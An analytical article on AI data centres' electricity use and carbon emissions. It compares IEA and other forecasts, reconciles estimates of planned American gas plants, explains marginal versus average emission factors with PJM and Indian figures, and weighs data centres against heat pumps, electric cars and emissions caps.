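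Until 2030, shortages are the main limit on how fast AI's electricity demand can grow. The largest technology companies planned to raise their investment by another 75% in 2026, and the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months. Yet the agency barely changed its central projection for 2030. It expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Developers also wait years for gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. Funding could run short too, because the industry's expansion now costs more than companies can pay themselves and depends on investors staying optimistic.

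The newest figure is slightly higher. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under the Stated Policies Scenario of November's World Energy Outlook. Evans explains that this scenario excludes pledges not backed by firm policy.

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, made a far higher projection in early 2025. They assumed that the supply of AI chips would keep growing exponentially, and calculated that AI data centres would then need 327 GW of capacity by 2030. If the data centres drew 80% of that on average, they would use 2,300 TWh a year, five times what the IEA expects AI-focused sites to use. Reaching that level from 155 TWh would require growth of about 70% a year, considerably faster than in 2025. The calculation shows what might happen if chips were the only constraint, but the supply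 of turbines and grid connections also limits growth.

The Headwinds case looks doubtful for the opposite reason. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 70 TWh a year, it would pass 700 TWh in 2029. Headwinds would therefore require a slump in the AI business, not just slower growth. A slump is possible, because much of the construction relies on borrowed money. But the growth in 2025 and the plans for 2026 make the upper half of the IEA's range more likely than the lower half.

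### Emissions grow more slowly than electricity

Data centres' emissions will rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use doubles, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026), a short account of the new Outlook. A 70% rise would bring emissions to about 310 Mt if measured from the 180 Mt of 2024, or about 355 Mt if measured from an estimated 210 Mt in 2025. In April the IEA had projected around 350 Mt for 2035, or about 2% of projected power station emissions worldwide.

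The projection of 350 Mt depends on cleaner grids as well as on a forecast of demand. Over 1,200 TWh, it works out to about 290 grams per kWh, a third less than the 430 grams of 2024. If the electricity got no cleaner, the same data centres would emit more than 500 Mt. Gabbatiss reports that in the central case, clean power rises from 40% of data centres' supply to 60% by 2035, with fossil fuels providing the rest.

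Emissions depend heavily on where companies build data centres. Kitson reports that by 2030 gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, while renewables will supply about 70% in the European Union. Even a forecast that correctly predicts the world's total demand can be badly wrong about emissions if more of the growth than expected takes place in Texas.

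This growth won't change AI's place in the ranking soon. The IEA's 2025 report put emissions in the Lift-Off case at up to 500 Mt in 2035, about 8% of what road vehicles emit now. Only growth on the scale of RAND's extrapolation would bring AI near the next sector up, the electricity used to cool buildings, which causes 1,300 Mt. At today's 430 grams per kWh, 2,300 TWh would cause about 1,000 Mt. But data centres are one of the few sectors whose emissions the IEA expects to grow this decade, along with road transport and aviation.

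### Where the world's extra electricity will go

Data centres account for a modest part of the growth in world electricity demand. The shares below are derived from the IEA's projections for 2024 to 2030, as given by Gabbatiss.

| Use | Extra demand by 2030 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1,936 TWh | 29% |
| Electric vehicles | 838 TWh | 13% |
| Air conditioning | 651 TWh | 10% |
| Data centres | 530 TWh | 8% |
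| Everything else | about 2,700 TWh | 40% |

In the faster-growth case, data centres' share rises to about 12%, roughly level with electric vehicles. More recent figures lead to the same result. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that world demand will grow by 3.6% a year to 2030, 50% faster than in the previous decade. That would add about 5,500 TWh in five years to the 28,600 TWh used in 2025. If data centres reach 950 to 1,000 TWh, their growth will account for 8 to 9% of that increase.

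Electric cars and many of industry's new machines replace fuel, so the growth in their electricity use shown in the table is less harmful to the climate than that of data centres and air conditioners, which usually don't. Air conditioning also puts more strain on the grid per kWh than data centres do, because people in the same city switch it on during the same hot afternoons. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025* reports that the IEA expects peak electricity demand to rise by 40%, mainly because of cooling.

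In the United States, by contrast, data centres account for about half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030, as they do in Japan. Industry, electric cars, air conditioning and all other uses account for the rest. The IEA's 2025 report projected that by 2030 the American economy would use more electricity to process data than to make aluminium, steel, cement, chemicals and all other energy-intensive goods combined.

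American electricity demand barely grew for years, but it will rise by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. If data centres account for half of that growth, their share of the country's electricity use will rise from 5% to about 9%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) already puts data centres first among the causes of growth in 2026, ahead of air conditioning and industry.

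This is one reason Americans and Europeans argue about AI's electricity more than people in India do. In India and most other developing countries, data centres are a small part of a much larger rise in electricity demand. A campaigner in Delhi who worries about new coal plants has good reason, unlike one in Virginia, to think about air conditioners first.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy could be using half of America's electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that they had overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, then at the Chinese technology company Huawei, calculated that communication technology might use 21% of the world's electricity by 2030, and 51% in the worst case. Their total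 included networks and personal devices as well as data centres. Data centres alone are on course to use about 3% by then.

Forecasts like these failed because they underestimated efficiency gains. Eric Masanet and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2020, found that the amount of computing in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Companies had moved work from half-idle servers in office basements to large, well-run facilities, where one server did the work of several and cooling took much less power.

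Those years are the best evidence for expecting growth in AI's electricity demand to level off, but most of the savings can't be repeated. A company that used as much electricity for cooling and other overheads as for computing could cut its total almost in half. The best large data centres now add only about a tenth for overheads, so there is little left to save. AI companies also already keep their expensive chips busy. Future gains have to come mainly from the chips and the models, which are improving even faster than servers did in the 2010s, but demand is also rising much faster.

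Some forecasters underestimated growth because they relied too heavily on the years when data centres' electricity use was flat. In 2016 the Berkeley laboratory expected American data centres to use 73 TWh in 2020. According to its later estimates, they passed that level by 2018 and used 176 TWh in 2023.

Forecasts made since the launch of ChatGPT have been both too low and too high. In 2023 Alex de Vries estimated that new AI servers might use 85 to 134 TWh a year by 2027. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025. That figure includes cooling, which the estimate left out, but they still reached the range about two years early. The IEA's forecast of January 2024 was too high. It expected data centres and cryptocurrency mining together to use about 800 TWh in 2026, and possibly 1,050 TWh. If data centres grow by 17% again and mining uses 150 to 200 TWh, the total will be 720 to 770 TWh.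 The agency also thought data centres might use 32% of Ireland's electricity by 2026, Gabbatiss notes, but the latest figures are still closer to 20%.

Forecasters are revising their numbers quickly. *The Power Behind AI*, by Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, points out that in December 2025 BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, raised its forecast of American data centres' power demand in 2035 to 106 GW, 36% more than it had expected seven months earlier. Rives and Dlin (2026) report that the Berkeley laboratory's estimates of American data centres' electricity use in 2030 differ by as much as 322 TWh. That is two thirds of what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

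Forecasts of other electricity demand are also uncertain. Latitude Media's *IEA AI is not a primary driver of electricity demand* reports that one annual Outlook raised its projection of total electricity demand by 6%, or 2,200 TWh, mostly for reasons other than data centres. That increase is more than four times the electricity data centres use today.

The 17% growth in 2025 was in line with the IEA's projection from that year, but one year is weak evidence for a ten-year forecast. Still, the agency's method of tracking chips, equipment and construction has done better than extrapolating past trends, whether rising or flat.

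### Three counts of America's planned gas plants

Much of the alarm about AI's future emissions comes from plans for gas plants that would supply American data centres directly. In August 2026 Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW of these planned plants, nearly double the figure at the start of the year (Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). Bloomberg estimated that such plants would emit 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The Environmental Integrity Project, an American campaign group, put their greenhouse gas emissions at 662 million tons, the figure Nelder uses. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants to be supplying data centres by 2030, and it expects all the world's data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

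The two emission estimates disagree much less than they seem to. Bloomberg's estimate, described in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026), covers 99 proposed plants with a combined capacity of 126 GW. It assumes that they will run at 60% of capacity, the industry average, and use fuel at the same rate as a typical single-cycle gas generator. The Environmental Integrity Project's report, by Bird and colleagues, covers 74 plants with a capacity of 143 GW. It adds up, in US tons, the most that each plant could emit under its permit or application, and uses its own estimates for plants that had not yet applied.

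One estimate turns into the other in three steps:

| Step | Capacity | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Integrity Project's figure | 143 GW | 662 million US tons |
| Convert to metric tonnes | 143 GW | 600 Mt |
| Run the plants at 60% of capacity | 143 GW | 360 Mt |
| Reduce the capacity to Bloomberg's | 126 GW | 317 Mt |

The result is within 1 Mt of Bloomberg's number. Running hours explain most of the difference between the two estimates. Emissions per kWh explain little of it, because both estimates imply about 480 grams, compared with 400 grams for a modern gas plant. The most efficient turbines are sold out for years, so developers are ordering simpler turbines and engines that burn more gas for the same electricity. Engines make up 45 GW of Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW.

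Bloomberg's assumption that the plants run at 60% of capacity is the more realistic one. An off-grid data centre needs spare generators in case one breaks down or demand jumps, and the IEA calculates that developers have to build 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. With a steady load, the plant would then run at 59 to 77% of capacity. GW Ranch, with 7.65 GW of turbines to supply 5 GW of power, falls within that range.

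The size of these lists also gives reason to doubt that companies will build everything on them. Running at full capacity, the Environmental Integrity Project's 143 GW would generate about 1,250 TWh a year, slightly more than every data centre in the world would use in 2035 in the IEA's central case. Global Energy Monitor's list is larger still, at 189 GW. Even if every US data centre left the grid by 2035, meeting BloombergNEF's 106 GW of demand with 70% spare capacity would require only 180 GW.

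Most of the projects are at an early stage. Only 16.9 GW of the 189 GW was under construction in mid-2026. Martos found that more than half of the projects tied to data centres had not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and that nearly a quarter had no start year. In Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*, Michael Thomas, founder of the research firm Cleanview, said that about 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically started operating. He expects 20 to 25% to do so this time, because so many depend on data centres that may never open.

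Applying that record to the longest list brings it close to the IEA's range:

1. If all 189 GW ran as Bloomberg assumes, at about 2.5 Mt per GW, the plants would emit about 480 Mt a year.
2. If companies complete 30%, that leaves 57 GW and about 140 Mt.
3. Thomas spreads the completed plants over ten years. In the four and a half years from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, companies would then finish about 26 GW, which would emit about 64 Mt a year.
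4. With a completion rate of 20%, the result for 2030 is 17 GW and about 43 Mt.

The IEA's range of 15 to 27 GW would emit 38 to 68 Mt on the same assumptions. The close match is partly luck. The 30% comes from decades in which most gas plants sold power to the grid, and an off-grid plant differs from those in several ways, some of which make it more likely to be built and others less. It doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, a stage at which many projects are abandoned. In 2025 developers withdrew more than 750 GW of proposed power plants of all kinds from American connection queues. But an off-grid plant depends on a single customer and is cancelled if that customer pulls out.

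The longer-term totals are harder to reconcile with the IEA's. If companies finished 57 GW by 2035, those plants alone would account for 40% of the 350 Mt that the agency projects for data centres worldwide. If they built all of Bloomberg's 126 GW, the plants would account for nearly all of the 350 Mt, even though that figure also includes data centres in China. The campaigners' totals and the IEA's projection therefore can't both come true. The 662 million tons is the most the plants could emit, and treating it as a forecast exaggerates the likely emissions several times over.

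Still, the IEA's range could prove too low. The agency published it in April 2026, before the list of proposals had finished doubling. An analyst at S&P Global told Rives and Dlin that about 55 GW of on-site capacity for data centres in North America was already in the first stages of construction. About 80% of on-site supply there runs on gas, so roughly 44 GW of this capacity would be gas-fired, more than two and a half times Global Energy Monitor's count of plants under construction. The two organisations probably differ on when site clearing becomes construction. If the higher count is right and companies finish those plants, the plants will emit about 110 Mt a year, nearly twice the estimate for all of the world's AI-focused data centres today.

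## What one more kilowatt-hour emits in each sector

The estimates of AI's emissions so far come from multiplying electricity use by average emissions per kWh, such as the 430 grams of CO2 for the world's data centres. An average is right for dividing up past emissions, but someone deciding whether to connect a data centre or a heat pump needs to know how much total emissions will change. On some grids that change is twice the figure calculated from the average. For a heat pump or an electric car, the calculation also has to subtract the emissions from the gas or petrol that people stop burning.

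*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses average emission factors to calculate what existing data centers emit. For a company choosing where or when to run a new one, it recommends modelling the resulting change in total emissions.

### A grid with three power plants

Grid operators generally run the cheapest plant first, then the next cheapest, until supply matches demand. Suppose a small grid has three plants. Their emissions are in tonnes per MWh, so 430 grams per kWh is 0.43 tonnes per MWh.

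| Plant, cheapest first | Maximum output | CO2 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 400 MW | 0 |
| Efficient gas | 400 MW | 0.4 tonnes |
| Coal | 400 MW | 0.9 tonnes |

The rates for gas and coal are close to the medians that Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, calculated for real American plants. When customers need 700 MW, the nuclear plant supplies 400 and the gas plant 300. In an hour they emit 300 × 0.4 = 120 tonnes, an average of 0.17 tonnes per MWh. Then a company opens a data centre that draws 200 MW:

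1. The gas plant has 100 MW to spare, and using it adds 40 tonnes an hour.
2. The coal plant supplies the other 100 MW, which adds 90 tonnes.
3. The data centre has therefore added 130 tonnes, or 0.65 tonnes per MWh.
4. The grid now emits 250 tonnes for 900 MWh, so its average has risen to 0.28.

Multiplying the data centre's 200 MWh by the new average assigns it 56 tonnes, less than half of the emissions it added. The other 74 tonnes appear in the accounts of the grid's existing customers, who haven't changed their electricity use.

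The figure of 0.65 is a short-run marginal factor, because the power plants are the same before and after. Over several years, companies build and close plants in response to demand, and the long-run marginal factor includes those changes:

short-run marginal = [E(D + Δ, K) − E(D, K)] ÷ Δ

long-run marginal = [E(D + Δ, K′) − E(D, K)] ÷ Δ

E is the grid's emissions, D is existing demand and Δ is the extra load. K is the set of plants that would exist without that load, and K′ is the set that exists with it. If developers respond to the data centre by building wind farms that supply an average of 120 of its 200 MW, and the gas plant supplies the other 80, the long-run factor is 32 ÷ 200 = 0.16. If they build nothing and the coal plant's owner postpones its closure to serve the data centre, the factor stays at 0.65 while the coal plant runs.

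The extra load can abruptly change what gets built. Wan and Li (2026), in *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning*, added 500 MW of data centres to a test grid and looked for the cheapest 15-year plan. Adding the data centres changed that plan from strengthening a power line to building a 400 MW gas plant.

The short-run factor suits a decision about which hour to run a computing job or charge a car. For a building or a boiler that will last 15 years or more, the long-run factor matters more, though it is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe the grid that would have existed otherwise. Neither factor is suitable for a national inventory. In one test system that Shi and Yan describe, applying the marginal rate to every customer's electricity use gave a total more than twice the grid's emissions.

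### Real figures from PJM and India

PJM is the largest grid operator in the United States, and its territory includes northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Shi and Yan reconstructed its fleet of roughly 700 fossil fuel units for every hour of 2025 and calculated which of them would respond to a new data centre campus. The grid's average emissions were between 0.27 and 0.36 tonnes per MWh each month. An extra 100 MW would have caused 0.65 tonnes per MWh in January and 0.69 in July, because PJM's nuclear plants and wind farms don't produce more when demand rises. Over January, a steady 100 MW would have caused 48,000 tonnes of emissions, compared with only 26,000 if calculated from the grid average.

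Those marginal figures are probably somewhat too high. The model leaves out the limits of power lines, and coal responds in 45 to 49% of the model's hours, whereas PJM's own five-minute data put coal at the margin only 21 to 28% of the time. A rough correction, using 0.4 tonnes for PJM's gas intervals, 0.9 for its coal intervals, 0.6 for those in between and zero for the few with negative rates, gives about 0.52 for January and 0.57 for July, still well above the average.

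A large data centre also changes which plant meets additional demand. In one January hour, the responding coal unit emitted 0.96 tonnes per MWh but had only 47.5 MW of spare capacity. A cleaner gas unit would have supplied the rest of a 100 MW increase, lowering the average for the increase to about 0.66 tonnes per MWh. For a 1 GW increase, the marginal rate before the increase was off by more than 10% in at least 60% of hours in every month except July.

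These errors matter to a company that moves work from one hour to another, but many of them cancel out over a longer period. Cote and Sun (2025) modelled the western American grid in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*. According to Shi and Yan, when Cote and Sun added a 200 MW load at 1,000 random combinations of place and hour, total emissions rose by 14% more than predicted from the marginal rates.

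India's figures show how the long-run factor can fall below the average. For 2012–13, the Central Electricity Authority (CEA) gave an average of 0.82 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. Its "operating margin", which leaves out plants that run regardless of demand and so roughly represents the short run, was 0.99. Its "build margin", which is based on the most recently built plants and is a crude guide to the long run, was 0.96. For 2023–24, Saur Energy reports an average of 0.727 and a build margin of only 0.552. Part of the build margin's fall comes from a change in method to include renewables. Even so, a data centre in India that leads to more plants like those built recently would add less CO2 per MWh than the average implies, while one in Virginia adds considerably more in the short run.

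### One megawatt-hour, four uses

A single subtraction allows a fair comparison between sectors:

net change = (extra electricity × marginal factor) − (fuel no longer burned × emissions per unit of fuel)

This section compares one extra MWh delivered to each of four uses. The inputs are round figures for typical equipment, mostly taken from the earlier example household.

- **Data centre.** It replaces no fuel, so there is nothing to subtract.
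- **Air conditioner.** A family's first one replaces no fuel either.
- **Heat pump.** It turns 1 MWh of electricity into 3 MWh of heat. A boiler that is 90% efficient would need 3.33 MWh of gas to supply the same heat, and 3.33 × 0.18 = 0.60 tonnes.
- **Electric car.** At 0.30 kWh per mile it travels 3,333 miles. Hausfather's typical American petrol car, at 22.2 miles per gallon, would burn 150 gallons, and 150 × 8.8 kg = 1.32 tonnes. A petrol car that does 35 miles per gallon would emit 0.84 tonnes.

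The table shows the result on three grids, in tonnes of CO2 per MWh. A minus sign means that total emissions fall.

| Use of one extra MWh | Clean grid (0.05) | Gas at the margin (0.40) | Coal at the margin (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | +0.05 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| First air conditioner | +0.05 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| Heat pump replacing a gas boiler | −0.55 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Electric car replacing a 22 mpg car | −1.27 | −0.92 | −0.42 |
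| Electric car replacing a 35 mpg car | −0.79 | −0.44 | +0.06 |

On a gas-powered grid, one MWh of electricity therefore adds 0.4 tonnes of emissions when used at a data centre and saves two or three times that amount when used in a typical American car. A heat pump saves less, and the saving depends on how much heat it delivers per MWh of electricity. If it delivered 3.5 MWh, it would save 0.30 tonnes rather than 0.20. On a freezing day, when it may deliver only 2 MWh, it would replace 0.40 tonnes of boiler emissions, which only offsets the emissions from generating its electricity.

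Each column heading can describe a real place. Cote and Sun found low and steady marginal emissions in the Pacific Northwest, which has a lot of hydropower, and often high ones in the coal-burning states around the Rocky Mountains. The 0.05 for a clean grid is illustrative and isn't one of their measurements. If a data centre drawing a steady 100 MW moved from the grid in the right-hand column to the one in the left-hand column, emissions would fall by about 745,000 tonnes a year.

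A heat pump cuts emissions when the marginal factor is below 0.60 tonnes per MWh. In PJM, replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump would slightly raise emissions at first under Shi and Yan's January figure of 0.65, but slightly lower them under the corrected figure of 0.52. A possible initial increase is a poor reason to buy another boiler, because the boiler would burn gas for its whole life, while the heat pump's emissions would fall as the grid became cleaner. If the long-run factor averaged 0.30, the heat pump would save 0.30 tonnes per MWh.

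New data centres and air conditioners sometimes replace less efficient equipment. An air conditioner that uses 1 MWh saves half a MWh if it replaces one that needed 1.5 MWh for the same cooling. A company that moves its computing from an inefficient server room to a data centre may also save electricity. But most of the growth in AI is new work, just as most of the growth in cooling comes from families buying their first air conditioner.

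The sums leave out manufacturing, oil refining, and leaks of methane and refrigerant, as well as the benefits of each use.

### What else a clean megawatt-hour could do

In the table, moving a MWh from the data centre to the heat pump saves 0.60 tonnes on every grid. Both uses draw the same electricity, so the grid's emissions cancel out and the whole saving comes from gas that is no longer burned.

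From that, we can estimate what people give up when a data centre uses limited clean electricity. Suppose a wind farm can produce one more MWh without emissions. If a new data centre uses it, total emissions stay the same. They would fall by 0.4 tonnes if the wind power replaced gas-fired electricity, by 0.60 if it ran a new heat pump, by 0.9 if it replaced coal-fired electricity, and by up to 1.32 if it charged a new electric car.

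Blaming the data centre for several of these losses at once would be double counting. If the data centre takes the wind power and a household installs a heat pump anyway, a gas plant has to generate another MWh, and the loss is 0.4 tonnes. If the household gives up on the heat pump, the loss is 0.60 tonnes.

There may also be no loss if a company pays for a wind farm nobody else would have built, since it takes no clean power away from others. The argument applies only where something other than customers' willingness to pay limits the supply of clean power, such as a shortage of grid connections. Verma and Covatariu describe two possible futures. In one, efficiency gains keep AI's share of world electricity at 3 to 5%. In the other, AI competes with electrified transport, heating, cooling and industry for clean power. By the arithmetic above, AI in the second future would do more harm to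 the climate than its own emissions alone would.

### Steady computing, cold evenings and hot afternoons

A data centre draws roughly the same power all year, while people use most of their heating on winter days and most of their cooling on summer ones. Companies may therefore have to build more generating and grid capacity for heating and cooling than for a data centre that uses the same energy over a year. A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW uses 0.88 TWh a year, enough to run heat pumps in about 243,000 homes like the example household's, at 3,600 kWh each. If each heat pump drew 2 kW on a cold evening, together they would need almost 490 MW, nearly five times as much as the data centre.

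The grid needs enough plants for that evening, but many of them would stand idle for most of the year, so heat pumps need more capacity than data centres for each MWh they use. In Shi and Yan's data, a gas turbine that runs only at peaks emits around 0.57 tonnes per MWh, more than an efficient gas plant, but it runs for relatively few hours. Data centres use power steadily, which gives owners more reason to build, or keep open, coal and gas plants that run day and night.

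In PJM, meeting a large increase in demand emits about the same per MWh in winter and in July, although the mix of plants differs. Coal and efficient gas plants supply almost all of the increase in winter, while peaking turbines and older gas-fired steam plants supply 30% of it in July. Running through the mild months doesn't reduce the emissions a data centre adds by much either. The grid's average falls to between 0.27 and 0.30 tonnes per MWh in spring and autumn because nuclear and renewable plants cover more of the demand, but gas and coal plants still supply the extra power.

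### Clean power by the year and by the hour

Most large companies report the emissions from their electricity under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private standard that allows two methods. The location-based method multiplies a company's consumption by the regional grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. According to Shi and Yan, this method would have assigned 47 to 59% of the emissions caused by a new campus in PJM in 2025 to other customers. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power a company has contracted to buy, so a company with enough wind and solar contracts can report zero.

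Companies usually match their contracts to their consumption over a whole year, which can hide mismatches within a single day. Suppose a company opens a 100 MW data centre and pays for a new solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours a day. The data centre uses 2,400 MWh in 24 hours and the solar farm produces the same amount, so the company reports zero emissions. But 1,600 MWh of the solar power goes to other customers during the day, and the data centre draws 1,600 MWh from the grid at night.

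| Which plants respond | Actual change in emissions per day |
|---|---|
| Gas by day and by night | 0 |
| Gas by day, coal by night | +800 tonnes |
| None by day because the grid has surplus solar, gas by night | +640 tonnes |

Annual matching is accurate only in the first case. As more companies buy solar power in the same region, midday surpluses become more common and the last row becomes more realistic. Hourly matching would require the company to have clean power in each hour it uses electricity, which in practice means adding batteries, wind or nuclear power to the solar farm.

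EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, compared hourly and annual matching in a model of the national grid in *Powering Data Centers* (2024). Hourly matching cut emissions more, but it added $25 per MWh to the price of power in 2030, against $11 for annual matching. The body behind the Protocol is considering whether to require contracts to match consumption hour by hour and come from the customer's own grid. Shi and Yan report that it plans a public consultation for spring 2027 and a new standard in 2028, by which time companies will have built many of the data centres now on order. Shi and Yan want companies to publish the emissions their load causes next to the location-based figure, which the revision would keep.

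### Modelling studies of added data centres

Several research groups have estimated how more data centres would affect American power stations. They run models that calculate the cheapest set of plants to meet demand, using different amounts of data centre load. The difference in emissions between runs is the marginal effect of the added load, and it accounts for at least some new plants.

Three groups compared growth in data centres with no growth. *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) modelled three regions that are due to host 82% of the country's data centre demand in 2030. *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (NC State, 2026) describes a model with 26 regions that also includes cryptocurrency mining. *Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, used a model from a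 federal laboratory. A fourth group, at the consultancy Rhodium Group, compared fast growth with moderate growth in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Compared with | Year | Increase in power station emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knittel and colleagues | No growth in data centres | 2030 | 20% in the Mid-Atlantic, 58% in Texas, 24% in the West |
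| NC State | No growth in data centres | 2030 | Up to 28% nationally |
| Clemmer and colleagues | No growth in data centres | 2035 | 19 to 29% nationally |
| Carter and colleagues | Moderate growth | 2035 | 6 to 13% nationally |

The Rhodium figures are lowest mainly because they cover only the growth beyond a baseline in which data centres already use 12% of the country's electricity in 2035. Developers can't add many plants before 2030, so existing coal and gas plants supply 55 to 85% of the extra electricity in that year. By 2035, developers have had time to build more, mostly solar farms if clean technology is cheap and fossil fuel expensive, and mostly gas plants if the opposite is true.

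In the NC State researchers' model, cheap gas lowers emissions before anyone adds data centres, because gas plants displace coal plants. But the idle coal plants are then available to serve the data centres, so each data centre increases emissions more. When gas is expensive, developers meet more of the new demand with renewables. A region with lower average emissions can therefore be a worse place to add demand.

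Policy also makes a large difference. Clemmer and colleagues projected that, under the policies in force when they did their modelling, coal and gas would provide more than 60% of the extra power for data centres in 2035. If efficient gas plants supplied all of that share, the long-run factor would be about 0.24 tonnes per MWh, and any coal would raise it. If Congress restored the clean-energy tax credits it cut back in 2025, wind and solar would meet nearly all of the growth in data centre demand after 2032.

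Clemmer and colleagues estimate that new American data centres will add 229 to 342 Mt of emissions in 2035, while the IEA projects 350 Mt for all the world's data centres. The two figures seem inconsistent because they measure different things. The IEA assigns data centres a share of power stations' emissions in proportion to the electricity they use. Clemmer and colleagues count the whole increase caused by new American data centres, including emissions from coal plants that would otherwise run less. They may also expect more demand. Their figure can't be fairly compared with the 1,300 Mt for cooling, which, like the IEA's projection, is based on average emissions.

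*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom Available* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of short-run and long-run emissions. It added between 10 and 150 GW of steady load to a model of the American grid. One set of runs allowed only the plants and batteries that existed in 2024, and the other let companies build more. Allowing new plants cut the emissions per extra MWh by up to 24%, mostly because efficient new gas plants ran in place of old coal and gas ones. But in both sets of runs, the extra power emitted more per MWh than the existing grid's average. In 2024, EPRI had expected emissions per extra MWh to fall much further, to 61 to 84% below the current average by 2035, but it assumed that the tax credits would continue.

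### Data centres that adjust their demand

Some computing, such as training a model, can wait a few hours or move to another region. In principle, a company can run it when wind and solar power are plentiful, much as a driver can charge a car overnight. *System-Level Impacts of Flexible Data Center Load Scheduling* (Mazumder and Sang, 2026) found that this flexibility lowered costs and emissions on a test grid with 2,000 connection points.

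Larger studies show that flexibility can also raise emissions. Knittel and colleagues modelled data centres that could shift up to a fifth of their capacity by as much as 24 hours. In Texas, where wind and solar supply 54% of the electricity in the model, this cut the region's emissions by up to 40%, enough to offset the growth in data centres. In the Mid-Atlantic and the West, emissions rose by up to 3%. Moving work out of the evening peak left steadier demand through the night, which suits coal plants. In the Mid-Atlantic, coal plants' average output rose from 50% to 59% of capacity.

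Raising the assumed cost of wind and solar in Texas by 30% cut the renewable share to 21%, kept coal plants open and eliminated the benefit of flexibility. The American grids that most data centres depend on are changing quickly, so a result for 2030 may not last, but the experiment shows that the outcome depends on what generates the power in the hours when demand rises.

*Shift or curtail* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger increase in PJM's emissions. It treated 30% of computing as fixed, 50% as movable and 20% as briefly interruptible. In the model, this flexibility cut system costs by 6% by 2038 and avoided 44 GW of new gas plants. But old coal plants ran much more, so their emissions rose from 23 to 216 Mt, and PJM's total rose by a third, from 411 to 547 Mt. In 2028 the increase in the total was only 2%. The model didn't allow any coal plants to close, so the 2038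 figure is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

Flexibility can also help companies comply with state rules without cutting emissions. In the same study, data centres moved 48 TWh of work within PJM in 2038. Most of it went from Virginia and Illinois, which require utilities to buy renewable power, to places with weaker requirements or none. Almost all of the saving came from avoiding those requirements.

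Even where flexibility works, data centres may need to cut their power use more deeply than the usual annual figures imply. Johnson and colleagues found that the existing American grid could supply 50 GW of new load if that load's yearly electricity use were cut by less than 0.1%. But in 14 of the model's 16 regions, that meant cutting more than 90% of the load for at least one hour. A company could shut down its computers for that hour or start diesel or gas generators, whose emissions the study leaves out.

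### When the law limits total emissions

A binding cap on emissions can cancel the effect of an extra MWh on total emissions, even if a dirty plant supplies it. The EU's Emissions Trading System is a cap-and-trade scheme for power stations, heavy industry, aviation and shipping, which together produce about 45% of the EU's greenhouse gases. Its cap is falling by 4.3% a year from 2024 to 2027, according to Climate Secretariat's *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2026).

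If a new data centre near Frankfurt causes a coal plant to burn more, the plant's owner has to buy more EU emission permits, called allowances. That leaves fewer for everyone else, and the price rises until a steelmaker or another power company cuts its emissions by the same amount. Total emissions under the EU's cap therefore stay the same, as they do when a household runs its first air conditioner.

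This market doesn't cover boilers and cars. National governments have targets for them, but households don't need allowances for the fuel they burn. A heat pump moves heating from an uncapped boiler to a capped power station, so it saves the full 0.60 tonnes per MWh instead of the 0.20 it would save on a gas-powered grid without a cap. An electric car saves the full 0.84 or 1.32 tonnes. As long as the cap holds, the case for putting boilers and cars ahead of data centres is strongest in the EU.

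A second market, ETS2, will extend the cap to heating and road fuels. EU countries have delayed its start from 2027 to 2028. Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked the European Commission to resist calls for another delay. Later that month, eight countries jointly defended the carbon market against such calls, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026).

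Once the second cap binds, a family that installs a heat pump will free up allowances for someone else's petrol, and none of the four uses will change the EU's total emissions by much. The new cap will be somewhat flexible, though. *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that ministers agreed in October to raise the number of allowances a reserve can release when the price passes €45 a tonne from 20 million to 40 million.

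Under a firm emissions cap, extra demand raises costs instead of emissions. In Khanal and colleagues' model of South Korea, the national cap falls from 190 Mt in 2028 to 83 Mt in 2038, and the cost of avoiding the last tonne rises from $10 to $160. The jump in coal use they found in PJM can't happen there because it would exceed the cap.

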